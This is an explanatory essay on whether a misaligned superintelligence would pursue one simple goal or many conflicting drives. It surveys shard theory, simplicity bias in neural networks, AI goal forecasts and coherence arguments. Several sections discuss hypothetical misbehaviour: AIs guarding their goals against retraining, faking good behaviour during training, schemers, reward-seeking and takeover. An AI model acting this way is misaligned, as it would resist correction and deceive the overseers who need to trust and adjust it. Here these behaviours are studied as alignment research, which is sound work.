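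This version of the argument is more plausible, though Ngo says he can't justify it rigorously. It also better answers the objection that the pressure would act only on beliefs. Ngo argues that the line between goals and beliefs is fuzzy, because wanting something is a lot like believing it would be good. He adds that an agent with conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also look for strange cases, much as moral philosophers do, and will need principles to decide them.

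But systematicity leads less directly to squiggles. The ranger still knows about individual animals, and a systematic agent could keep caring about many particular things as long as it had a principle for trading them off. In the 2023 post, Ngo had already doubted that the simplest values would be about tiny physical patterns. He argued that even a superintelligence would think about the world at many scales, so "maximize intelligence" or "maximize power" might be about as simple for it as any goal about molecules, and much closer to what it wanted before. He thought "maximize human flourishing" might be nearly as simple.

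### An AI that guards its goals

Ngo then asked whether anything would stop an AI's goals from becoming as simple as possible. One possibility is that engineers might prevent this by looking inside the network for signs of trouble, or by training it on cases designed to expose bad behaviour. He thinks this could well work, but people who expect squiggle maximizers mostly doubt it.

The objection he finds most compelling is that the AI would resist having its goals simplified. If its goals change, it will stop working towards what it wants now, so, given the choice, it will give up some simplicity, and even some intelligence, to keep the goals it has. An AI that wants a hundred things would be about as unwilling as we are to become a squiggle maximizer. The objection doesn't get weaker as the AI gets smarter, because a smarter AI is better at noticing the danger and preventing it.

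The paperclip maximizer guards its goal for the same reason. If this reasoning holds for an AI with a simple goal, it should also hold for an AI with complicated ones. Anyone who argues that a squiggle maximizer would be dangerous because it guards its goal therefore has to explain why the AI that became one didn't guard its earlier, complicated goals.

An AI may be unable to protect itself while gradient descent is still adjusting its weights. Carlsmith finds a tension in such arguments. An AI has a reason to fake good behaviour in training only if its goals will survive the training. If it knows that further training will reduce them to something simpler, faking gains it nothing. In Ngo's story, the AI behaves well for the sake of its goals while those goals are changing, which is possible only if it doesn't foresee the change or has no better option. Some current models reason about how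 training will change them, so it isn't safe to assume that a superintelligence would fail to notice.

Ngo says his objection applies mainly to squiggles and is much less reassuring about other misaligned goals. An AI that succeeded in protecting several bad goals would still be misaligned.

### Near misses

Even if training stopped at something more complicated than squiggles, the result might mean nothing to humans. David Udell argued this in 2022 in *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, where he tried to make sense of a blunt answer from Yudkowsky. Somebody had asked whether an AI that killed everyone might develop "godshatter", Yudkowsky's word for the jumble of drives that evolution left in humans, and do things we would find amusing or cool. Yudkowsky said no, and that nothing works that way.

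Udell argues that training is very unlikely to produce a near miss, meaning a set of goals that differs from human values but keeps some of what humans care about. Udell treats training as a search that favours simple solutions and accepts the first one that works well enough. Human values are complicated, so a near miss would have to be complicated too, and many far simpler goals would do just as well in training. If each extra bit of description halves the chance that the search picks a particular goal, a goal that takes 1,000 more bits to describe is less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros.

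Complicated goals also far outnumber simple ones, so the halving alone doesn't guarantee a simple result. That helps Udell's critics only a little, because very few of the complicated goals would be close to human values. One critic gave a better reply, which is that real machine-learning systems don't follow a pure simplicity prior and the outcome depends on the path training takes. A goal that appears early can influence what the AI does and therefore what it learns next, in ways that keep the goal in place. The critic thought a misaligned AI could therefore end up with several nonhuman values.

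Carlsmith points out an odd consequence of assuming that training selects only for simplicity, whatever path it takes. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, an AI that had spent its whole training collecting gold coins should end up trying to maximize hydrogen. He is sceptical of this prediction. Most stories about misaligned AI give it a goal with some connection to its training, such as getting gold in general, which seems more believable.

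Another of Udell's readers pointed out that engineers aim at something, and that a rocket aimed at Mars is quite likely to miss by a little. Udell answered that a deceptive AI would seem on course for Mars throughout training and then head for an unrelated target after release. The reader compared that to a crash on the launchpad, and expected people to have some technique for avoiding it. So Udell's argument is fairly strong for an AI trained on an arbitrary task, and weaker for one trained on human writing and human approval.

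### What the theory of neural networks adds

Researchers have good evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) surveys work on untrained networks with random weights. Most of these networks compute simple functions, and the probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. This is close to the halving that Udell's argument depends on. But the bias is weaker when engineers choose settings that make a network behave more chaotically.

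Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a striking result about weight decay, a common form of regularization that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes some function. For networks that can run the same layer in a loop, the smallest total weight that can compute the function is about

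K / log₂ K

if the smallest weight the network can store counts as one unit. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long needs about 50,000 units. The formula becomes exact only as K grows without limit. It implies that an ideal training process with a suitable amount of weight decay would compress about as well as any method could.

The theorem is weaker support for Ngo than it sounds, because it is about the best possible network, and Musat leaves open whether real training produces one. It is also about everything the network computes. An AI's goal is only a small part of that, so the simplest network overall might not have the simplest goal.

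Simplicity also has to compete with accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost,

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of bits the rule wastes on each example by predicting badly. Imagine a network that has to tell water birds from land birds. It could look for water in the background, a rule that takes, say, 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per photograph. Or it could look at the bird, which takes 1,100 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit. The background rule costs less up to 2,500 photographs, and after that the bird rule does. The researchers tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and as the amount of data grew,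 the networks switched from one kind of clue to another much as it predicted.

If goals behave like these rules, more training favours a more complicated goal whenever that goal earns more reward. The exception is deceptive AIs, which all behave equally well in training whatever they want, so D is the same for all of them and only L matters. Ngo expects goals to simplify in this case, and the formula supports his view.

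But the differences in L may be tiny. An AI clever enough to deceive its makers already has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and everything else they care about. Carlsmith points out that such an AI can specify a complicated goal by pointing to a concept it already has, instead of describing the goal from scratch. If it had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, it could give each one a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest goal over an average one would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. He presents this as a rough intuition, but if it's anywhere near right, a fairly weak force of another kind could outweigh simplicity.

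There is also less reason to want simple goals than simple beliefs. Simple theories are useful because the world often follows simple patterns, but Carlsmith notes that there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match unless some form of moral realism is true. Even for beliefs, nobody has proved that the simplicity of an individual network makes it predict well, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). The paper also cites work that traces the bias toward simplicity to ReLUs, a standard component of neural networks, and finds that ReLUs suit image recognition much better than tables of data. A bias that comes from one component isn't good evidence that all intelligent minds compress their goals.

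Training may simplify the AI's whole way of choosing actions, not only its goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests that this could favour very general motives, such as seeking reward, because one such motive can produce good behaviour in every situation with fewer parameters. But training can also favour speed. An AI can act faster on a drive that applies in only one kind of situation than on a general aim, because it doesn't have to work out what the aim requires. Training that favours speed could therefore produce an AI with many such drives.

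## The argument that training leads to many goals

Training rewards an AI in one situation at a time, which is the main reason to expect it to produce many separate drives. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries something, gets a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to do the same thing again if the score was high. The simplest version of the rule is

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the AI took, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to that action. R is the reward and η sets the size of each step. θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and the gradient ∇ measures how strongly each of them affects the probability of the action.

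Only one situation appears in the formula. Suppose an AI is rewarded for fixing code in the morning and for cheering up lonely users in the afternoon. When a fix is rewarded, the rule strengthens whatever in the network made that fix more likely, which might be a liking for tests that pass. Parts of the network that had no effect on the fix have a gradient of zero, so they don't change. In the afternoon, the rule might strengthen a liking for being thanked. After millions of rounds, the AI could have many motives, and no step would have required them to be consistent with each other.

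Two motives do compete if they lead to different actions in the same situation, since one action will usually get more reward. But this competition resolves only the conflicts that come up in training. If the AI never has to choose between passing tests and being thanked, the competition doesn't determine which it will want more.

### Godshatter

The usual example is human evolution, in which a process with one criterion produced a creature with many wants. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, pointed out that natural selection promotes genes only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of themselves they leave, including copies in relatives. Yet people use contraception, eat sweets and listen to Bach. In his words, one utility function had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

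He thought an animal that wanted only to spread its genes was possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving animals don't breed, and it would be curious whenever curiosity was likely to help spread its genes. But it would have to know a great deal, and no brain had represented the idea of natural selection until about two centuries ago.

Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason like that. A squirrel can't work out that fat eaten in autumn leads to offspring in summer, but it can learn which foods taste good. So evolution produced rewards for eating, building nests, helping siblings and much else, each tied closely to behaviour but only loosely to reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This required a much smaller change to the brain than making it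 pursue fitness directly.

This explanation also gives a reason to doubt that AIs will turn out the same way. Yudkowsky blamed the splintering mainly on evolution's inability to redesign a whole brain at once, and partly on the limits of early brains, which could use only short-term desires. He allowed that another billion years of natural selection might produce creatures that cared only about fitness. The first apes knew nothing about natural selection, but a language model has read about reinforcement learning before it gets its first reward, so it could aim at the reward directly.

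Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, points to another difference in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He says evolution first designed innate drives such as hunger, and those drives then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. He expects AI programmers to write the innate drives themselves, as a reward function, which leaves only the second step. Godshatter is about the first step, in which evolution's single criterion produced many innate rewards, and programmers could avoid that by writing a single reward. An AI might still end up with many goals, but only if learning from a simple reward can produce them.

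### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training can lead to many goals. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts grow into a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones where it formed.

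Shards can get more sophisticated. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch in front of it, then to move around to find one, and eventually to keep track of where the pouch might be. The shard started as a reflex and now involves a model of the world, but it is still directed at juice.

Godshatter traces people's many wants to the many rewards that evolution encoded in the genome. Pope and Turner say the genome contains only crude reward circuits, and that learning produces the variety of wants. Their theory is the better argument that an AI would have many goals, because it implies that even a simple reward could produce many values if different behaviour earned it in different situations. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), asked whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless,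 coherent optimizer or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

Several critics think Pope and Turner underrate the role of genes. One compared the theory to the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and another cited twin studies, which show that differences in people's traits are partly inherited. Inherited differences don't refute the theory, since people could inherit slightly different reward circuits and learn different values from them. But if the critics are right that genes specify much of what people want, humans are weaker evidence that training on a simple reward leads to many goals.

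The theory is also vague about what a shard is. Udell and Noosphere89, in a reference entry on shard theory, describe shards as computations in a network that steer behaviour and get stronger when they lead to reward. A reader of one discussion asked how many neurons make up a shard, and whether neurons can move from one shard to another. Without answers to such questions, nobody can count an AI's shards or tell when two have merged.

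### A forecast of mixed goals

The authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the next few years of AI, had to choose goals for the AIs in their story. They imagined Agent-3, an AI that does the work of a human research engineer and mostly learns from automatically scored tasks. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, listed six kinds of goal it might have:

- the goals in its written instructions
- what its developers really intended, where the instructions fail to capture it
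- a distorted version of either
- reward, or scoring well on whatever the company measures
- proxies, which are things that went along with reward in training, and generally useful things such as knowledge and resources, now wanted for their own sake
- anything else, including ideas from science fiction or conclusions the AI reached by moral reasoning

A distorted goal might be a looser idea of honesty that lets the AI score better. As an example of a proxy goal, Kokotajlo imagines an AI that learned to use computers by playing thousands of games. If somebody later added a score counter to its office chat program, it might neglect its work to raise the score.

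He and two colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. They made separate estimates for two ways of combining goals.

| | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
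| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and useful things | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The three men disagree a lot about particular goals, but adding up the first six rows shows that they expect about the same number of kinds to be prominent, at 2.6, 2.5 and 2.5. All three expect a mixture. The AI could have many more than two or three goals, because a single kind, such as proxies, can contain many.

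An AI that weighs its goals against each other looks for ways to serve all of them at once, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity. An AI with different goals in different situations doesn't do this. Kokotajlo describes a company that maximizes profit unless an obvious disaster strikes nearby, in which case it stops everything else to help. If it were weighing profit against relief work, it would also send money to help with distant disasters and prepare for the next one nearby. He also imagines a person who thinks about their job and their political activism separately, and so never notices an easy way to help the cause at work.

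These are guesses about an AI at roughly the level of a human engineer, and Kokotajlo calls the forecasters "extremely uncertain". He thinks such an AI might have consistent goals in familiar situations and behave unpredictably, though still competently, in very unfamiliar ones. A superintelligence able to rearrange a galaxy would be in a very unfamiliar situation.

### Many motives or one general one

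In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to compare such possibilities. In their model, motives compete during training, and a motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score another AI gives its work.

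Very different AIs could get the highest possible reward. One might want the reward itself, or something close to it. Another, which they call a schemer, might want paperclips in the distant future and behave well to keep its influence until then. A third might have what they call a kludge, a set of motives that together produce the behaviour that training rewards. It might like passing tests, even tests that contain mistakes, and like saying whatever impresses the judge. None of these motives has to be useful everywhere, so a kludge can include habits and rules that aren't really goals.

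Kludges work badly on new tasks. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the AI may know what would earn a high score but have no specific motive to do it. A general desire for reward, or for long-term power, would lead it to do what scores well, so training strengthens the general motive. If this happens often enough, the general motive comes to dominate. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn broad patterns, which help with every text, more readily than they memorise particular passages.

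But developers may use only a few scoring methods. One motive for each method might then be enough to cover nearly every task the AI meets. This is a reasonable defence of kludges, although it suggests a few motives rather than a thousand. Training also stops long before behaviour is perfect. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores, so an AI can keep motives that aren't the best for earning reward.

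In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen concedes that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its motives, which "might be the dominant cause" of what it ends up wanting. It also leaves out culture. Much of what people want comes from other people rather than natural selection, and he expects AIs to influence one another too once they can remember and communicate well enough.

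Mallen also doubts that an AI with a kludge tuned to its training tasks would be good at carrying out highly unprecedented strategies, such as taking over the world. If he's right, the AIs that managed it would be more single-minded than misaligned AIs in general, and it would be a mistake to infer what they want from what most AIs want. He and Shlegeris do allow that some kludges would lead an AI to seize power given the chance.

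### Values that change with the situation

The critic of Yudkowsky who uses "monomaniacal" to mean having unchanging goals set out his case in a 2026 essay. Instead of giving each outcome one score, he proposes a utility function with two inputs,

U(outcome, context)

so that an agent can prefer X to Y in one context and Y to X in another. A monomaniacal agent is then the special case in which the context makes no difference. He makes three claims about training, and concludes that nobody can confidently predict what a superintelligence would do over the long run.

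He first claims that AIs start out strongly biased towards changing values, because there are far more ways for values to change than to stay fixed. An agent that scores each of ten outcomes as good or bad can do so in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If it can score them differently in each of three contexts, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Only about one in a million of those has the same scores in all three contexts, and with realistic numbers of outcomes and contexts the fraction is close to zero.

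But this count would show that fixed values are unlikely only if training began by picking a function at random, with every function equally likely. Neural networks strongly favour simple functions, and a function that ignores context is simpler than one that doesn't. The count also treats an agent's values as changeable even if they differ only in one context that the agent will never meet.

He also claims that fixed values are hard to build. A network turns observations into actions, so it works out what it values at any given moment from what it observes. To have fixed values, it would have to arrive at the same ranking from every possible observation, and even a modest camera image can take an enormous number of forms. This shows that perfectly fixed values are unlikely, but an AI with only roughly fixed values could still be dangerous.

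The remaining claim, that training for good performance doesn't select for fixed values, is more convincing. Two AIs can do equally well on every training task and have different goals in other situations. Even so, training must select for some stability. An AI that works on a project for a week will do badly if its goals change partway through. As companies train AIs on longer tasks, they should get AIs whose goals last at least as long as the tasks, though perhaps no longer.

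The essay also cites the good behaviour of current language models. They can describe how an AI might take over, yet none has spontaneously tried to exterminate humanity. The essay takes this as a sign that their goals don't stay fixed for long enough to lead to such an attempt. Byrnes instead thinks they behave well because they mostly imitate people.

### Pessimists who expect a mess

The people most worried about AI generally don't expect it to have one simple goal. When Ngo asked for odds, Yudkowsky gave a rough one-in-four chance, or odds of 1:3, that a superintelligence would mostly make squiggles. He allowed for an error of up to a factor of a hundred either way, which would put the odds anywhere between 1:300 and 100:3, or a probability between about 0.3 and 97 per cent. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how likely squiggles are, but it does show that he wasn't relying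 on them.

He described two ways an AI could end up with goals far more complicated than human ones. In the one he found most obvious, gradient descent creates preferences much faster than natural selection and human learning do, and a significant fraction of them survive when the AI reflects on what it wants. He thought the second step was much less likely than the first, but not impossible.

The other route starts with the AI's first method for revising its goals, which may contain many accidental quirks. If the AI uses this method to decide what to change about itself, it may never find a reason to remove the quirks, in which case they become permanent.

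Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict complicated goals in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response, quotes them as saying that the preferences of a mature AI will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike ours. The book illustrates this with short scenes about Mink, a chatbot from an invented company called Galvanic, whose imagined goals become more and more complicated. The critics complain that the chapter relies on fiction, including a dialogue between two aliens, instead of evidence from existing AI systems. The complaint is fair, because the scenes help readers imagine how a chatbot could come to want something bizarre but give no reason to think this more probable.

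Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sums up the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It* as "a complex tangle of strange alien drives". He objects to the word "alien" because AI companies first train their models on an enormous amount of human writing. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the book's website, concedes that a few drives loosely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence. But the book suggests that an AI probably won't start to care about something just because its training data mentions it. On this view, an AI's goals come from whatever earned reward, and they are complicated because the training process is complicated.

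### Ruthless, but with how many goals?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that future AIs will by default be ruthless, which might seem to support the view that a misaligned AI would have a single goal. His argument starts from the difference between imitation and reward. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and then produces similar writing. Byrnes illustrates how much imitation contributes with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the right proof with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, a model that had learned from human text might manage 1 in 1,000, and all the later training might raise this to 30 per cent. On these numbers, imitation improves the odds by 47 orders of magnitude and everything else improves them by a factor of 300. Imitation also brings human decency, since most people who write kindly aren't secretly planning harm.

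Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. It would learn facts by observing the world, but all its competent behaviour would come from reward, as he thinks it does in brains. It wouldn't pick up human habits by watching humans. He imagines someone without social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but doesn't come to care whether the man gets any. Most people do care a little, because they have innate drives to sympathise and fit in. Byrnes thinks an AI without such drives would treat people as another complicated mechanism to exploit, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that supplies those drives. He adds that language models would become more like this if they depended more on reward and less on imitation.

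Byrnes predicts that the AI will be callous, but a callous AI could still have many goals. The observer in the queue could want ice cream, warmth, music and many other things without caring about anyone. Elsewhere Byrnes has called it plausible that AIs will care about many things that went along with reward, "in weird and specific ways". He also expects them to keep learning as they work, so their goals could keep changing.

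Byrnes disputes one of the usual reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be single-minded, which is that it would be a pure consequentialist, caring only about how the world ends up after it has acted. He agrees that it would have some preferences about outcomes, because such preferences make an agent effective, but he thinks it could also care about how it acts, as a person who wants to be a good friend does.

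One counterargument is that pure consequentialists would outcompete everything else. Byrnes replies that an AI only needs to be consequentialist enough to reach a position where it has no competitors. John von Neumann cared about many things besides results, and a million sped-up copies of him could probably still stop anyone from building a rival.

He gives more weight to the argument that training favours AIs that do nothing but pursue high reward. He thinks this is a real danger for the kind of AI he expects, if its reward depends only on outward behaviour. An AI shaped that way might have very few goals. But this argument is separate from the one about Ahmed, which would apply just as well to an AI with a thousand goals.

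## Whether conflicting drives would merge as an AI reflects

Training may leave an AI with conflicting drives, but a superintelligence could examine and rewrite them. Many writers on AI expect it to end up with a single consistent set of preferences. They argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences keeps losing things it wants, and that a clever enough agent would notice the losses and fix the inconsistency that caused them.

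### Paying to go in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. She would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant at $6,000, because the title is grander and the pay only a little lower. For the same reason, she would rather be a full professor at $5,000 than an associate at $5,500. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes she has her original contract back and has lost $60, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

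Her preferences are circular because she wants both pay and prestige but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. She chooses by pay when the difference in pay is large and by prestige when it is small. An AI's preferences could also be circular if different drives controlled different comparisons.

She can avoid this particular dean's trap by thinking ahead. If she knows he will make only three offers, she can foresee that she would accept the last one and be back in her original job, minus the fees. So she stops after the first change, in a job she prefers to her original one.

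But a cleverer dean can exploit her even if she knows his whole plan. He first offers her the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that too, she can choose freely between the assistant post and the full professorship. She reasons backwards from that last choice, where she would take the assistant post. She prefers the associate post to the assistant post, so she would accept the dean's second offer. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate post, even after paying $20, so she accepts his first offer and pays for a job she could have chosen for free at the end.

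Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational because, in some possible situation, they make an agent pay for what it could have kept for free. The argument doesn't show that an AI will ever meet someone who exploits its preferences as the dean does. It also doesn't establish which preference the AI should give up. The academic could break the circle by setting an exchange rate between money and prestige, but she would still want both.

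### Options that an agent never ranks

An agent may also have no preference between two options without considering them equal, like the student who couldn't rank law against music. Such preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can have incomplete preferences without losing anything.

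His title refers to a claim that had circulated among AI safety researchers for about fifteen years. They said certain theorems prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, specifies which preferences fit a utility function, but not what happens to agents whose preferences don't. Money-pump arguments come closer, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

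Thornley gives the example of a person who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she loses a dollar.

She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg alone to the album. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if it knows what offers are coming, can think ahead, and has transitive preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). An AI could therefore leave some conflicts between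 its drives unsettled without being exploitable.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He compared an agent with such preferences to a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member insists on pepperoni and another on mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they aren't circular. He thought financial markets work this way. They are very hard to exploit, yet a market has no utility function, because its behavior depends on how wealth has come to be distributed among the traders.

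Four years later, he and a co-author retracted part of this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose John and David share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though they both prefer pepperoni.

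They would do better with a contract in which each gives up his veto some of the time. Suppose that over a hundred evenings the contract changes twenty mushroom pizzas to anchovy and twenty anchovy pizzas to pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but twenty more pepperoni pizzas and twenty fewer mushroom, which makes both of them happier. When they sign, they draw random numbers to decide who gives up which veto, with the odds set to keep the amount of anchovy the same. After the draw, the pair are closer to having one complete ranking. Likewise, an AI whose drives veto each other has a reason to rewrite itself as a utility maximizer.

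Wentworth and his co-author admit it is odd that John and David ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign the contract. If they thought ahead while trading, John might accept the anchovy in the hope of exchanging it for pepperoni, and they might not need a contract. The argument also assumes that they expect the same offers and that their negotiations don't break down. So it gives an AI a reason to merge its drives if those drives work by short-sighted vetoes, but it doesn't refute Thornley, whose agent thinks ahead.

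### A weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group can combine its members' preferences. It applies to an AI if we treat each drive as a member with its own utility function. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, states three assumptions. Each drive satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the AI as a whole satisfies them too, and whenever every drive is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI. It follows that the AI's utility function is

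U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ

where each u is the utility function of one drive and each c is a fixed number. With the slightly stronger assumption that the AI never ranks an option lower when every drive likes it at least as much, none of the drives' weights is negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with a pair of gambles. Suppose an AI has one drive for paperclips and another for staples. In the first gamble, heads satisfies both drives and tails satisfies neither. In the second, heads satisfies only the paperclip drive and tails only the staple drive. Each drive has an even chance in both gambles, so each is indifferent between them, and the AI must be indifferent too. Since the AI goes by expected scores,

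½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(paperclips only) + ½U(staples only)

If satisfying neither drive scores zero, the score for satisfying both is the sum of the scores for satisfying each alone.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the AI is already consistent, so it doesn't show that an AI will become consistent. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon show in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that if the drives and the AI can have incomplete preferences, the result is a set of possible weightings instead of one. Hänni also doubts that the theorem fits the human mind, since a person may have preferences that don't belong to any one part of them. The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. A drive's utility function has no natural unit, so doubling all its numbers and halving its weight changes nothing.

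### A bargain

Drives might instead settle a conflict by bargaining, as people with separate interests do. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for such cases in 1950. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree, and the Nash bargain is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

A weighted sum and a Nash bargain can lead to very different results. Suppose two drives each want all of one divisible resource, and every extra bit is worth as much to them as the last. The first drive gets a share x and the second gets 1 − x. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is

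0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which keeps rising until the first drive has everything. If both fallbacks are zero and the drives have equal power, the Nash bargain maximizes x(1 − x), which is largest when each drive gets half.

| Share for the first drive | Weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The second drive gets nothing if its weight is slightly lower than the first's, but it would lose only a little if its bargaining power were slightly lower. If the drives' powers were 0.6 and 0.4, the first would get 60 per cent of the resource. The split also depends on what each drive could get without an agreement. If the powers were equal but the first drive could secure 40 per cent without an agreement, it would get 70 per cent with one.

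Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* discusses a close connection between bargains and weighted sums. For any efficient bargain of this sort, some set of weights makes the agreed outcome score at least as high as any other. In this example the weights would have to be equal. But equal weights give every possible division the same score, so an AI that adopted them would have no particular reason to keep to the even split.

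An AI whose drives bargained afresh over every choice would also violate independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If two drives wanted a resource that couldn't be divided, the Nash bargain would be to toss a coin for it. The AI would strictly prefer the toss to giving the resource to either drive, but independence rules out preferring a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. The losing drive would want to toss again, so the bargain would last only if something inside the AI enforced it.

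*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about an AI that acts on behalf of all humanity, argues that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. The same argument would give a divided AI a good reason to prefer a weighted sum if it maximized expected utility, as the essay assumes, but an AI whose drives keep bargaining doesn't maximize it.

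Whether the drives would merge into a weighted sum or bargain with each other depends on how the AI works. If a single planning process compares plans by one overall score, and each drive only adds something to that score, then no drive can bargain by withholding its cooperation, and the result will be a weighted sum. Bargaining is more likely if the drives can get in each other's way, for instance because each has its own plans and memories or controls different behaviour. Not every drive would need a veto. A reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested that in humans it's enough for some part of the mind to be able to block a particular decision.

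An AI might also never reach a compromise between its drives. If different situations activate different drives, as shard theory predicts, the drives active when the AI rewrites itself could lead it to remove the rest. A drive could prevent its own removal only if it had some influence on the AI at that moment, or had earlier led the AI to foresee the danger and guard against it.

Even a fair bargain between two drives could leave an AI with one goal. Each drive in the example would value an even chance of the whole resource exactly as much as a guaranteed half. They could therefore agree to toss a coin once and delete the loser, since beforehand the toss would be as good for each of them as an even split.

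### Copies that are far apart

A superintelligence that spread through space would probably do so by sending out copies of itself. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a copy at one edge would wait 200,000 years for a reply from a copy at the other. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant galaxies off from each other altogether. Even an AI that started with one goal might therefore end up as many AIs with different goals.

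Distance by itself doesn't change what a copy wants. Two copies that both want as many paperclips as possible, no matter where the paperclips are, have no conflict, although they may act differently because they know different things. They would conflict if each wanted only the paperclips it made itself, so an AI about to copy itself would need to make sure its goal wasn't selfish in this way.

Accidental changes are a bigger danger, but engineers know how to make them rare. Suppose each copy of a file has a one in 1,000 chance of some particular error. If an AI keeps three copies and uses the version most of them share, the error gets through only if at least two copies have it. That happens about three times in a million, and more copies make it rarer.

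Exact copies of an AI's files could still come to differ, though. As an agent learns more, it may find that its goal doesn't cover some new case, like the agent that valued air and then discovered that air is a mixture of gases. Two copies that made the same discovery a million years apart could settle the question differently. The problem would be worse for an AI with unsettled conflicts between its drives, because its copies could also resolve those conflicts in different ways.

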